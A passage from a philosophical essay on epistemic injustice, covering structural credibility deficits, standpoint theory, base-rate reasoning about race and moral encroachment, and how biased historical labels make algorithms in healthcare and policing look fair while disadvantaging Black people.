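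Anderson's objection goes further, because it applies even to hearers who have no prejudice to correct. The abstract of Anderson's *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) points to the cumulative effects of millions of individual transactions. Such effects can arise when hearers rely on markers of credibility, such as a degree or a standard accent. In a hypothetical inquiry into damp housing, 100 white and 100 Black tenants submit written statements. They all know equally well what is wrong with their flats, but the chair gives full weight only to statements in formal English. Because of the schools they attended, 80 of the white tenants write this way and only 40 of the Black tenants do. The inquiry therefore gives full weight to twice as many white tenants as Black tenants, although the chair would treat any two identical statements alike.

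Anderson compares individual virtue in such conditions to private charity amid mass poverty, because both do some good but leave the cause in place. She wants equal access to education, since unequal schooling distributes the markers unfairly. She also wants integration, since segregation turns ordinary loyalty to one's own group into disbelief of another. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* (Schlüter, 2021) quotes her definition of integration as "comprehensive intergroup association on terms of equality". Anderson does not dismiss virtue, and thinks institutions can help it work. For instance, a hiring panel that has time to read applications and must give written reasons is more likely to catch its own prejudices than one that decides in ten minutes.

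Fricker has accepted much of this. In a lecture abstract published by the University of Bristol, she describes how the idea of testimonial injustice has expanded from exchanges between individuals to include Anderson's structural kind.

Christman agrees with Anderson about structural remedies but replies that they also depend on individual attitudes. Affirmative action in the United States may be a proper response to structural injustice, but many white people resent it because they don't share its purpose, and this has made it less effective. Christman adds that a policy may not be legitimate if it has no connection with the values of the people who must live under it. It is hard to deny that such a connection helps a policy work, but strictly requiring it for legitimacy would be worrying because that could let a prejudiced majority block remedies for its own prejudice.

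Schlüter objects to integration itself. Segregation can harm Black people, but spaces they control have also let them develop ideas without white supervision. Black newspapers, journals and music carried criticism of white supremacy that people could not safely voice elsewhere. Schlüter therefore prefers Tommie Shelby's distinction between desegregation, which removes barriers so that people *may* mix, and integration, which requires them to. Anderson allows stigmatised groups "places of refuge", but mainly to help them cope with integration, and she expects an integrated public to bring about racial justice.

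The two views conflict less if the demand for integration applies to schools, juries and police forces and not to every club or church. A jury's decisions bind everyone, so Black citizens have a claim to serve on it, while white citizens have no similar claim to join a Black reading group. Schlüter is right that new ideas can come from separate groups, since the term "sexual harassment" came out of a women's group.

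This raises the question of who will carry out these reforms. Garrau's *La reconnaissance des savoirs marginaux*, a review of Amandine Catala's 2025 book *The Dynamics of Epistemic Injustice*, discusses Catala's proposals for inclusive public deliberation and a state duty to remember colonialism, which would include opening colonial archives and changing school curricula. Garrau objects that privileged people may resist learning from deliberation, and that states have usually favoured the dominant view. She argues that dominated groups have to organise and force these matters onto the agenda. Doan's *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice* (2018) similarly criticises theories modelled on Fricker's for making such collective struggles hard to see.

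### Why agreement among the powerful can be weak evidence

If prejudice, refused concepts and missing history affect what people believe about society, they may also affect what people believe is right. Mills counted such moral errors as white ignorance, and held that many white people sincerely thought they were acting well while they upheld white domination. The argument for distrusting moral agreement among the advantaged can be set out as follows:

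1. To judge a practice well, people need to know what it does to those affected and weigh their complaints fairly.
2. People who benefit from a practice and have power over those it harms can often ignore the complaints.
3. They also have a motive to do so, and their society may supply excuses.
4. These influences affect most members of the advantaged group in the same direction.
5. Agreement is strong evidence only if people would probably not have agreed had the claim been false.
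6. So agreement among the advantaged that such a practice is just is weak evidence that it is.

An example with numbers makes step 5 more precise. Suppose a Jamaican sugar planter would have a 95% chance of defending slavery if it were just and a 90% chance if it were unjust, because his income depends on it. Someone who starts out undecided and hears him defend it should become only about 51% confident that slavery is just. Hearing a second planter with the same income and friends defend it adds even less. But the chance that a planter condemns slavery is 5% if it is just and 10% if it is unjust, so an undecided listener who hears him condemn it should become about 67% confident that it is unjust. People's testimony can therefore be much better evidence when it goes against their interests than when it serves them.

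In the lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Anderson examines how Britain came to see slavery as wrong. She argues that powerful people's moral reasoning tends to reflect their interests, and that opinion changed largely through contention, where people challenge a practice and demand an answer from those who defend it. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published a popular autobiography in 1789. Campaigners boycotted sugar and sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade in 1792. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed an abolition act less than two years later.

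Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment whose results could correct moral beliefs. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would turn to violence or refuse to work. There was no general massacre, and many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves. Planters still called this idleness, so even a clear result did not persuade people with a stake in the old system. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Historians disagree about how far economic change, rather than moral argument, ended slavery.

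An objector could say that the argument undermines itself. It seems to assume that slavery and racial domination are wrong, and most advantaged people today agree, including the professors who make the argument. If agreement among the advantaged is weak evidence, why should we trust it here?

Part of the answer is that the argument does not apply to every belief that advantaged people share. Their belief that murder is wrong, for example, gives them no special benefit because it protects everyone. The belief that slavery is wrong deprived slaveholders of power over other people, and it survived a long dispute in which enslaved people took part, so its origin counts in its favour under step 5. Steps 2 to 5 are also claims about psychology and evidence, which someone could test without first deciding whether slavery was wrong.

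Step 1 is different because it assumes that everyone's complaints deserve fair weight, which a convinced white supremacist would deny. Anderson asks whether the supremacist's view could survive without the habits that protect it from challenge, such as refusing to hear the people it degrades. That is a reasonable test, but it already treats those people as entitled to a hearing, so it does not prove him wrong from premises he accepts. The argument is therefore not morally neutral, although it can still show someone who accepts equal standing that their more specific opinions are unreliable. As with white ignorance, explaining why people hold an opinion does not show that it is false.

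### Do the oppressed know better?

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from Marxist ideas, holds that social position affects what people are likely to know. It also holds that marginalised people can understand some matters better, especially how power works. This is a more careful claim than saying that people without power judge well, which does not follow even if power distorts moral judgement.

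One reason to expect this, from Pohlhaus, is that people on the margins have to understand those with power over them. In Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, a Black housekeeper learns what she needs to survive because her wealthy white employers talk in front of her as if she were not there. Schlüter adds that marginalised people often notice a mismatch between accepted ideas and their own lives, and cannot safely ignore it. But he also stresses, following Medina, that not all of them gain this insight, and that those who do usually gain it through effort and discussion with others in the same position.

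The advantage is also limited to certain subjects. A Black driver may know better than any statistician how the police treat him, but he cannot learn from nine stops how often they stop white drivers. Oppressed people also have interests, and members of a group may share a mistake for the same reasons that planters did. Black people disagree with one another about policing and affirmative action, so there is no single view for a listener to adopt.

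In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises a common way of applying standpoint theory. A white colleague had offered him a story because she thought a Black writer should write it. Táíwò points out that people who receive such offers have usually had advantages, such as a good education, that others in their group lack. "Listening to the most affected" then means deferring to whoever is in the room, while people in prison or without a secure home are left out. He adds that suffering does not reliably teach people anything, and that deference can let the listener avoid responsibility for working out what is true.

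Táíwò doesn't conclude that people should stop listening, since a seminar won't learn more about prisons by ignoring its only Black member. But deference changes who has authority in a conversation without changing who could join it, and Táíwò would rather put the effort into building institutions and getting practical results. His example is Flint, Michigan, a mostly Black city that switched its water supply to the local river in 2014. Residents complained of discoloured water and rashes, and officials told them the water was safe. The residents knew something was wrong, but they couldn't tell how much lead was in the water by looking at it. They worked with scientists from Virginia Tech, whose tests found dangerous levels of lead, but they still needed new pipes.

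## Whether a belief that fits the statistics can still wrong someone

The historian John Hope Franklin gave a small dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the evening before President Clinton was to present him with the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As Franklin walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. He suggested she try a uniformed attendant, and recalled in his memoir that "all of the club attendants were in uniform". Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all the attendants were Black.

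Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, uses this episode to raise a problem that the Maycomb trial does not. The jurors disregarded strong evidence that Tom Robinson was telling the truth, but the woman at the club seems to have followed her evidence, since almost every Black man she could have met there was an employee.

### Gendler's dilemma

A base rate is how common a trait is in a group, and people who ignore base rates make mistakes. Gendler illustrates this with an example from a CIA handbook. A pilot reports that a Cambodian plane attacked him, and tests show that he identifies planes correctly 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. So when he reports a Cambodian plane, he is right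 in 12 cases out of 29, or 41%, although most people who hear the story put the figure well above 50%.

Ignoring base rates about race gives up accuracy in the same way, but anyone who uses them will treat people differently because of their race. Gendler concludes that living in a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". Many people choose to give up accuracy. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, most participants accepted higher insurance premiums in riskier neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up.

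Gendler adds that people who know the statistics but reject racism need mental effort to suppress the associations they have absorbed. In response, *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that they can avoid this effort by arranging their surroundings so that nothing activates the associations. That may help with unwanted thoughts, but it does not help an insurer, who has to estimate the risk to set a premium.

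The real episode is not a very good example of the dilemma, because the woman ignored Franklin's suit. Suppose the club had 50 Black attendants and 5 Black members, and one attendant had changed into a suit to go home. Five of the six Black people in ordinary evening clothes would then be members. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu removes the clue of clothing by imagining a club where staff and guests dress alike. Five of the 500 guests are Black, as are all 50 staff. A guest named Agnes sees a well-dressed Black man near the coat check and concludes that he works there. Given only his race, the probability that she is right is 50 in 55, or 91%.

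Agnes seems to have done something wrong, but philosophers disagree about what. Philosophie.ch (2022) lists four possible explanations of the wrong in Franklin's case. The woman's belief may have been rational, and her only mistake was acting on it. The belief may have been rational but morally forbidden. Statistics may never justify a belief about a particular person. Or she may have needed better evidence because of the moral stakes.

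### What the statistics support

Evidentialists hold that a belief's justification depends only on the evidence. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner uses this view to deny that there is any dilemma. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), she argues that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, so we can condemn them on epistemic grounds alone.

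This reply works well for many familiar cases. Gendler notes that in the mid-1990s, Black arrest rates for homicide were more than ten times white rates in 23 of the 80 largest American cities. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, but we could infer very little about an individual even from a true tenfold difference. Suppose that each year one person in 10,000 commits a homicide in one group, and ten in 10,000 do in another. Even in the second group, 99.9% of people kill nobody that year. Someone who uses the base rate correctly will therefore believe that a stranger from either group is not a killer.

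Averages can mislead in a similar way. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes Spencer, a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip less than his white diners and cites studies that found a difference in averages. Basu grants for the sake of argument that Spencer's belief is rational. But if, for example, white diners tipped 17% of the bill on average and Black diners 15%, and tips in both groups followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a randomly chosen Black diner would tip less than a randomly chosen white diner only about 61% of the time. Waiters may also contribute to the difference, if those who expect small tips give Black diners worse service. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* argues more generally that projecting past social statistics into the future is harder to justify than it looks.

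Agnes is a harder case for the evidentialist because 91% is a high probability. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, argue that her reasoning still fails. She knows that few Black people at the club are guests. To conclude that this man is probably not a guest, she has to assume that he is typical of the Black people there, and new information as minor as a glass in his hand could overturn that assumption. She then has to get from "he is probably not a guest" to "he is not a guest". That step also needs justification, because someone with a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose without knowing that it will.

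The point about the lottery is persuasive, and it explains why Agnes should leave the question open. The point about typicality is weaker. If she has looked for other clues and found none, 91% is a reasonable estimate, and people rely on such estimates when they check a weather forecast. So evidentialism can explain why Agnes should not believe outright that the man is staff, but it has more trouble explaining what is wrong with thinking that he probably is.

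### Whether prejudice can be rational

Gardiner's reply also faces the difficulty that people can only respond to the evidence they have, and a prejudiced society may give them misleading evidence. Endre Begby argues that a prejudiced belief can therefore be rational. As Basu explains, Begby holds that once people have absorbed a prejudice as a background belief, evidence against it does not easily change their minds.

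In one example, Solomon believes that women are worse than men at abstract thought. Fricker considers him irrational if he still believes this after studying with very capable women. Begby replies that such a belief is about women in general and allows for exceptions. A selective university would admit capable women whether or not Solomon's belief was true, so meeting them there gives him little reason to abandon it. He would need evidence about women who had not been chosen for their ability. Similarly, someone who had learned from every teacher and newspaper that Black people were dishonest might reasonably regard one honest Black neighbour as an exception.

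This is right about the generalisation, at least while Solomon has no better evidence, though a university library would probably contain some. But it does not justify how he treats his classmates. He has seen their work, and direct evidence of someone's ability should outweigh a belief about the average member of a group. If he still discounts what a particular woman says about a proof, he makes a mistake even by the standard that excuses his general belief.

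Basu reports Begby's view that people who grow up in deeply prejudiced surroundings, with no access to contrary evidence, are victims too, and that it would be perverse to blame them for the predictable results. But the people they misjudge may still have a complaint, since a hearer can wrong a speaker without being to blame. In such cases the remedy lies mainly with the schools and newspapers that supplied the evidence, because telling the hearer to reason more carefully would not help.

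### Whether a belief can wrong someone by itself

Basu thinks one person can wrong another by what they believe about them, apart from anything they do. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging. In one of Basu's examples, a security guard named Jake believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. Jake hates his employer and doesn't care about theft, so he behaves as he would if he thought the purse was hers. Basu holds that he has wronged Jada anyway, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them. Jada is wronged even though she never finds out, just as a man is wronged when his partner secretly cheats on him, even if he never learns of it and comes to no harm.

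An evidentialist can reply that the wrong lies in what caused the belief or in what follows from it. In Jake's case nothing follows, so the wrong would have to lie in the cause. Suppose Jake had watched Jada take the purse off a shelf and walk past the till, though she had paid for it earlier and left it on the shelf for a moment. He would have the same false belief about her, but she would have much less reason to resent it. This suggests that her complaint in the original case is about how Jake formed his belief, which he presumably did because of her race. Basu could answer that a belief's basis is part of what makes it the belief it is. If so, the two sides agree about most cases and differ mainly over whether to call the belief or its basis the wrong.

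Enoch and Spectre raise a different objection, about degrees of confidence. They imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. The drinker's partner goes from 10% to 80% confident that the drinking has started again, but stops short of believing it outright. The drinker would resent this for the same reason as an outright belief. Likewise, a guest who thought only that Franklin *probably* worked at the club would still have been open to criticism. So the theory needs to cover confidence as well as belief, but then it seems to require people to ignore evidence. Agnes would have to think, "The evidence makes it 91% likely that he is staff, but I am less confident than that for moral reasons." It is doubtful that anyone can sincerely think this, because accepting that the evidence makes something 91% likely already means being about that confident of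 it.

Enoch and Spectre also argue that a theory of doxastic wronging could defeat itself. The philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned that accepting that morality and evidence can conflict may help people who make unfair attacks on political correctness. If Saul is right, believing in doxastic wronging would do political harm, and people would then have a moral reason, by the theory's own standard, not to believe it. But a theory can be true even if believing it has bad effects, as Enoch and Spectre accept, and Basu denies that the effects would be bad.

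Enoch and Spectre still need to explain why the complaint feels natural. They suggest that people owe one another things closely related to belief, such as looking for more evidence or keeping an open mind. They also compare the wish that others think well of us with the wish to be attractive to someone, which can matter a great deal even though nobody does wrong by failing to feel attraction. The comparison works poorly for race, because a Black guest at the club wants other guests not to decide who he is by looking at his skin, and he doesn't need their admiration for that. They can do as he wishes without believing anything against the evidence.

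### How the cost of a mistake might raise the standard of evidence

If Agnes should keep the question open, how much evidence would let her close it? According to moral encroachment, a belief needs more evidence to be justified when being wrong would be morally worse. Basu introduces the idea with a waiter who says he is "pretty sure" that no dish contains nuts. That is enough for a diner who dislikes nuts, but not for one with a deadly allergy, although both have heard the same words. The diner's risk is to herself, and moral encroachment extends the same reasoning to the wrongs a believer risks doing to others.

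A simple formula illustrates the idea. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of believing it if it is false, and M the cost of missing it if it is true. Believing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not believing it has an expected cost of p × M. Believing becomes the cheaper choice once p passes the threshold

t = F/(F + M).

If believing something false is as bad as failing to believe something true, the threshold for belief is a probability of 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. A probability of 0.7 is therefore enough in the first case but not in the second.

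This is a simplification, since it puts numbers on moral harms. F also counts only the harm done by false beliefs, which leaves out part of Basu's view. Basu thinks Agnes would wrong the man even if he did turn out to be staff, because she has ignored the history that kept Black people out of such clubs.

In Agnes's case, the probability of 50 in 55 equals the threshold when F is ten times M. Agnes may therefore believe that the man is staff only if insulting a member is no more than ten times as bad as waiting a little longer for a coat. Most people would say it is much worse than that, so the formula gives a plausible answer. But if the club hired another 450 Black attendants, the probability would rise to 99%, and the insult would have to be more than a hundred times as bad as the wait for the formula to rule out her belief. It seems odd that the club could make Agnes's assumption acceptable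 by filling more of its low-status jobs with Black workers.

Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, avoids this result by denying that a high probability is always enough to justify accepting a claim. Suppose a stadium sells 25 tickets but 500 people are in the stands. Any given spectator is 95% likely not to have paid, yet it would be wrong to fine one of them on this basis. Similarly, if one company owns 90% of a town's buses, a court should not hold it liable for an accident on that evidence alone. But the court could rely on a witness who identified the company's bus, even if that witness is right only 80% of the time. If the witness named the wrong company, that mistake would need explaining, whereas the company's share of the buses would be the same whichever bus had caused the accident.

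Bolinger thinks weaker statistical evidence can still be good enough when little depends on it. Her test is whether treating a claim as certain would change what it is best to do. If Agnes were certain that the man worked at the club, it would be best to hand him her ticket. Because she isn't certain, it is best to find someone who is clearly an attendant, so she shouldn't take the claim for granted. In another of Bolinger's cases, a bored guest takes Franklin for an attendant and walks towards him to ask for a drink, knowing that all staff wear nameplates and that a mistake will be obvious before anyone speaks. This is acceptable because the worst outcome is a wasted walk. It would also be acceptable to mistake Franklin for an attendant if he had come to a Halloween party dressed as one, since he could easily have avoided giving that signal.

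Bolinger argues that the real mistake does harm mainly because it is repeated. Being taken for an attendant once is embarrassing. But many people use race as a shortcut for judging status, so a Black professional faces the same error in hotels, universities and courts. Each instance makes it harder to be treated as someone with authority. The woman at the club knew, or should have known, that she was adding to this pattern. For the same reason, it is not enough for Agnes to ask politely. If guests ask only Black men whether they work there, Black members still bear a burden that white members do not.

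One objection is that moral stakes can also lower the threshold for belief. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations that high moral stakes seem to make *easier* to justify. Suppose a teacher wonders whether a Black pupil has suffered racist bullying, and missing it would be four times as bad as wrongly suspecting it. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.2, so the teacher could believe the bullying happened even though it probably didn't. That can't be right. The teacher should ask the pupil, and can do so without believing anything yet. A defender could say that moral stakes only raise the threshold, but would then have to explain why they never lower it.

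The objection about confidence also applies here, because the formula covers when to believe something, not how likely to think it is. Sarah Moss's answer, as Basu summarises it, is that someone who reasons from a group statistic to an individual has to keep in mind that this person may be an exception. Moss applies this requirement to beliefs about probability as well. But Agnes's estimate of 91% already includes a 9% chance that the man is an exception, so it is unclear what else she has to consider.

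It may be better to accept that the estimate wrongs nobody. Agnes owes it to the man to keep treating him as someone who may be a guest, and she can do that while knowing exactly how many of the staff are Black. This weakens Gendler's dilemma, because people can keep an accurate base rate without drawing an insulting conclusion from it.

### When accurate data carry an injustice further

This solution is not available to everyone. Agnes can leave the question open and find an attendant, but an insurer has to set a price. It can do so using the probability alone, without believing that a particular customer will make a claim. If using accurate statistics this way is wrong, a theory about belief will not explain why.

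Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, instead offers an explanation that concerns actions. Hellman starts with two ways past injustice can affect data. It can make the data inaccurate, as when prejudiced managers give Black employees lower ratings than their work deserves. It can also create real differences between people, which accurate data then record. If a state underfunds schools in Black neighbourhoods, some pupils will leave without skills that employers want, and a fair test will show this.

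Better measurement removes a gap between groups only if inaccurate measurement produced it. Suppose that 60 in every 100 white employees and 60 in every 100 Black employees do good work, but managers recognise all 60 of those white employees and only 40 of those Black employees. A more accurate measure would give 60 for both groups, and the gap would disappear. Now suppose that unequal schools have left 60 in 100 white applicants and 40 in 100 Black applicants with the skills for a job. Even a perfect test would show that gap, because the injustice happened to the applicants before they took the test.

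Hellman argues that such differences matter morally even when the data are right. The principle is that we have a reason not to do something if it will compound a prior injustice. To compound an injustice, someone has to base a decision on it or its direct effects, and thereby make its harm worse. Hellman's clearest example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die during the next year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The abuse then costs her money as well as injuring her, because the insurer has used it to set the price.

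The principle also covers people who do not know the victim's history. Aliyah attended an underfunded school and lacks the skills an employer wants. Hellman holds that an employer who rejects her for lacking those skills bears some responsibility for extending the harm, even though it did not reject her because of her schooling. Darnell earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him for being Black. A lender that wants to avoid relying on his income might use his credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have damaged these too, so using them could bring the same injustice back.

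The principle may ask too much. A bank that ignored every effect of past injustice could lend to people who were unable to repay, harming both them and the bank. Hellman answers that the principle gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour results from abuse he suffered himself. Hellman accepts that the principle might make a difference only at the margins, such as when a rejected applicant is almost as qualified as the successful one. This makes the principle easier to accept but less useful, since it does not specify how much weight an employer should give to the injustice.

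A company acting alone may also be unable to follow the principle. If one insurer charges everyone slightly more to spread the cost of covering abused women, its other customers may leave for a cheaper competitor. Hellman therefore suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers, and cites a count of 42 American states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. A law also spreads the cost among all the companies and their customers, which answers the complaint that an innocent company should not have to pay for someone else's wrongdoing.

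Decision-makers will rarely be certain that injustice caused a particular difference. Hellman replies that they should act on the best evidence, and that the reason is stronger the more likely injustice is to be the cause. This is sensible for a difference such as the racial wealth gap, whose causes historians have documented, but it is harder to apply to one person. Darnell may have a poor credit history because of discrimination, bad luck, or overspending, and the lender cannot tell how much each contributed.

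It is also unclear why the cause should matter so much. Hellman considers Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and brother are in prison. If a family history of crime predicts reoffending, a parole board could use it to keep Brett in prison longer. This seems unfair even if Brett was merely unfortunate rather than wronged. Hellman is open to extending the principle to misfortune, but is more confident about injustice. But the extension would give an employer some reason to overlook nearly every weakness in an application, since almost all of them are partly the result of bad luck.

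Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, gives a reason that does not require tracing the cause. (Jorgensen is Bolinger's later name.) Jorgensen argues that citizens are entitled to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. The state may use statistics to predict crime only if people can know which facts will count against them and can choose to avoid those facts. Brett could not choose his family, so the board should not hold it against him, whether or not anyone had wronged him. The same argument rules out using poverty or other signs of unjust distribution as evidence that someone will break the law. But it depends on the state's special power to punish, so it does not give Darnell a similar complaint against a private bank, and his case still seems to need Hellman's principle.

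## How historical data carry past judgements about whom to believe

Hellman's principle applies even when data are accurate, but records can also be wrong. Many facts about people enter a file only because someone reported them and an official believed the report, so a dataset can preserve an old credibility deficit.

### From event to label

No blood test or scan can confirm migraine, so doctors rely mostly on what patients tell them. Suppose a health insurer wants to find members who have migraine and offer them a preventive treatment. It trains a model on old medical records, with a label of 1 if a doctor entered a diagnosis code for migraine and 0 otherwise.

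Before a person's attacks can lead to a 1 in the data, the person has to see a doctor and mention them. Some people keep quiet because they expect the doctor to dismiss them, and others cannot afford the visit. The doctor then has to believe the account. A doctor who suspects the patient of exaggerating or wanting strong painkillers may enter "headache" or nothing, and notes that express doubt may influence the next doctor. Even a doctor who believes the patient has to choose from a fixed list of codes, and may file an unusual description under "other".

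The people who build the dataset make further decisions. They may drop members whose insurance lapsed for part of the year, which removes many people in insecure jobs. If a patient reported migraine on a questionnaire but the doctor entered no code, the dataset's builders have to decide whose word to use, and if they base the label on codes, they always use the doctor's. Finally, they label everyone without a code 0, so someone whose doctor did not believe them gets the same label as someone who has never had a headache.

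Credibility can therefore affect what patients mention, what doctors accept and whose statement becomes the label, but cases also go missing for other reasons. In a hypothetical group, 200 people have migraine and the records contain only 100 of them. Of the 100 missing people, 45 never saw a doctor because of the cost, 15 expected disbelief and said nothing, 30 told a doctor who did not believe them, and 10 dropped out of the data when their insurance lapsed. Credibility explains the 15 who said nothing and the 30 who were not believed, or 45 of the 100 missing cases. Nobody could work this out from the finished dataset, which has a 0 for some of the missing people, as if they did not have migraine, and no entry for the others.

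Labels in criminal justice data involve similar substitutions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Researchers who tested it counted defendants as reoffending if the police arrested them again within two years, although the police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. *It's COMPASlicated* (Balakrishnan, 2022) summarises a critique of such datasets by Michelle Bao and colleagues. Courts may detain defendants who are likely to flee, but the datasets record only whether someone missed a court date, which people often do because of work or childcare. Bao and colleagues also cite a finding that officers' entries for race were inconsistent for every group except Black people. A comparison between racial groups can therefore depend on an official's judgement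 about who belongs to them.

### A model with no errors in the records

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have migraine. The records contain 180 of the cases in group A and 100 of those in group B, and nobody has a false diagnosis.

A model is calibrated for a group if its scores match how often the recorded label is 1. Its average score for the group then equals the recorded rate, which is 18% for A and 10% for B. The true rate is 20% in both, so the model slightly underestimates the risk in A and estimates half the true risk in B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which the predictor remained calibrated to the biased labels however much bias the researchers added to one group's labels.

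Next, imagine that the insurer builds the most accurate model its records allow, one that flags exactly the people with a recorded diagnosis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded cases | 180 | 100 |
| Share of recorded cases flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Share of true cases flagged | 90% | 50% |
| True cases among people not flagged | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 100 of 900 (11.1%) |

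This model misses half of the people with migraine in group B, and someone it does not flag in group B is more than four times as likely to have migraine as someone it does not flag in group A. But an auditor who checks the model against the records will find no missed cases and no false alarms in either group, so it will score perfectly on any fairness measure that compares the groups' error rates.

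Demographic parity does show a difference, because it compares the share of each group that the model flags, here 18% and 10%. But an auditor cannot tell from this comparison why the shares differ. If only 111 people in group B had migraine and doctors had diagnosed 90% of them, the records would again contain 100 cases, but the unequal shares would mostly reflect a real difference in health. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that developers who train on historical data because they lack unbiased labels risk making "a false claim of fairness".

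The direction reverses when officials record one group more heavily and the label leads to punishment. If 200 of the 1,000 people in each group carry cannabis, but the police search group B far more often, they might arrest 10 people from A and 40 from B. A model calibrated to these arrests would give the groups average risks of 1% and 4%, even though they behave identically. Credibility excess can add to the problem when a court believes an officer over a truthful defendant and a false charge stays on file. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How does structural racism impact on data and AI?* (2021) distinguishes people whom data systems leave "unseen" from those who are "overseen". The same person can be both, for example if their medical records omit an illness and the police hold a long file on them.

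### Health costs in place of health needs

Under-recording is well documented in American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used scores, insurance claims, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

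At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a threshold without this gap by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

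The software did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care over the year, and its predictions were well calibrated for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

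Black patients were sicker on average, and a score based on illness would have selected many more of them for the programme. Selection rates alone could have suggested that the software favoured them, since they made up about 12% of the sample but almost 18% of the automatically selected group. When the researchers trained otherwise similar models on different labels, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

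Not all of the missing $1,801 is evidence of disbelief. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Every patient in the study had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from a doctor if they lack transport or can't leave work. Black patients may also trust the health system less, and doctors may misjudge their pain. In a trial in Oakland, Black men randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white one. This suggests that the relationship with the doctor matters, but it doesn't show whether the doctors believed what the men told them.

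Other writers put more weight on access. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, attribute Black patients' lower use of care largely to the barriers they faced in obtaining it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* lists access, insurance coverage, referral patterns and how clinicians respond. Only some of these factors involve a judgement about a speaker, and nobody has measured how much of the cost gap each one explains. The label was unfair to Black patients whichever factors explain the gap, but teaching doctors to listen better would not help patients who cannot get to the clinic.

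The study describes the software as it was about a decade ago. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in data on nearly 3.7 million patients and began working with the researchers on a different label. Their first attempt reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue more generally that algorithms fail because of how people build them, and that their faults are easier to diagnose and fix than those of human psychology. This case supports their argument, but only because the researchers had access to the label and to separate data on health, and most outsiders have access to neither.

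### People whom the police never stopped

Police records usually leave out people whom officers saw and decided not to stop. This can conceal discrimination from anyone who studies only the records.

Imagine that officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians who behave in the same ways. In each group, 100 people seem threatening, and officers stop all of them and use force against 40. Officers also stop 300 other Black pedestrians on weak pretexts and use force against 30 of them, but they stop no other white pedestrians. The records will show force in 40% of stops of white people and 17.5% of stops of Black people (70 of 400). An analyst might conclude that the police were harsher towards white people, although officers used force against 70 of the 1,000 Black pedestrians they saw and only 40 of the 1,000 white ones.

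*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that, under plausible assumptions, any racial discrimination in stops makes comparisons among the people stopped understate discrimination in the use of force. Collecting more details about each stop does not solve the problem. Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had studied earlier. An analysis that assumes no bias in the stops implies that officers handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. Knox and colleagues estimate about 56,000. Allowing for bias in the stops also raised their estimate of the share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

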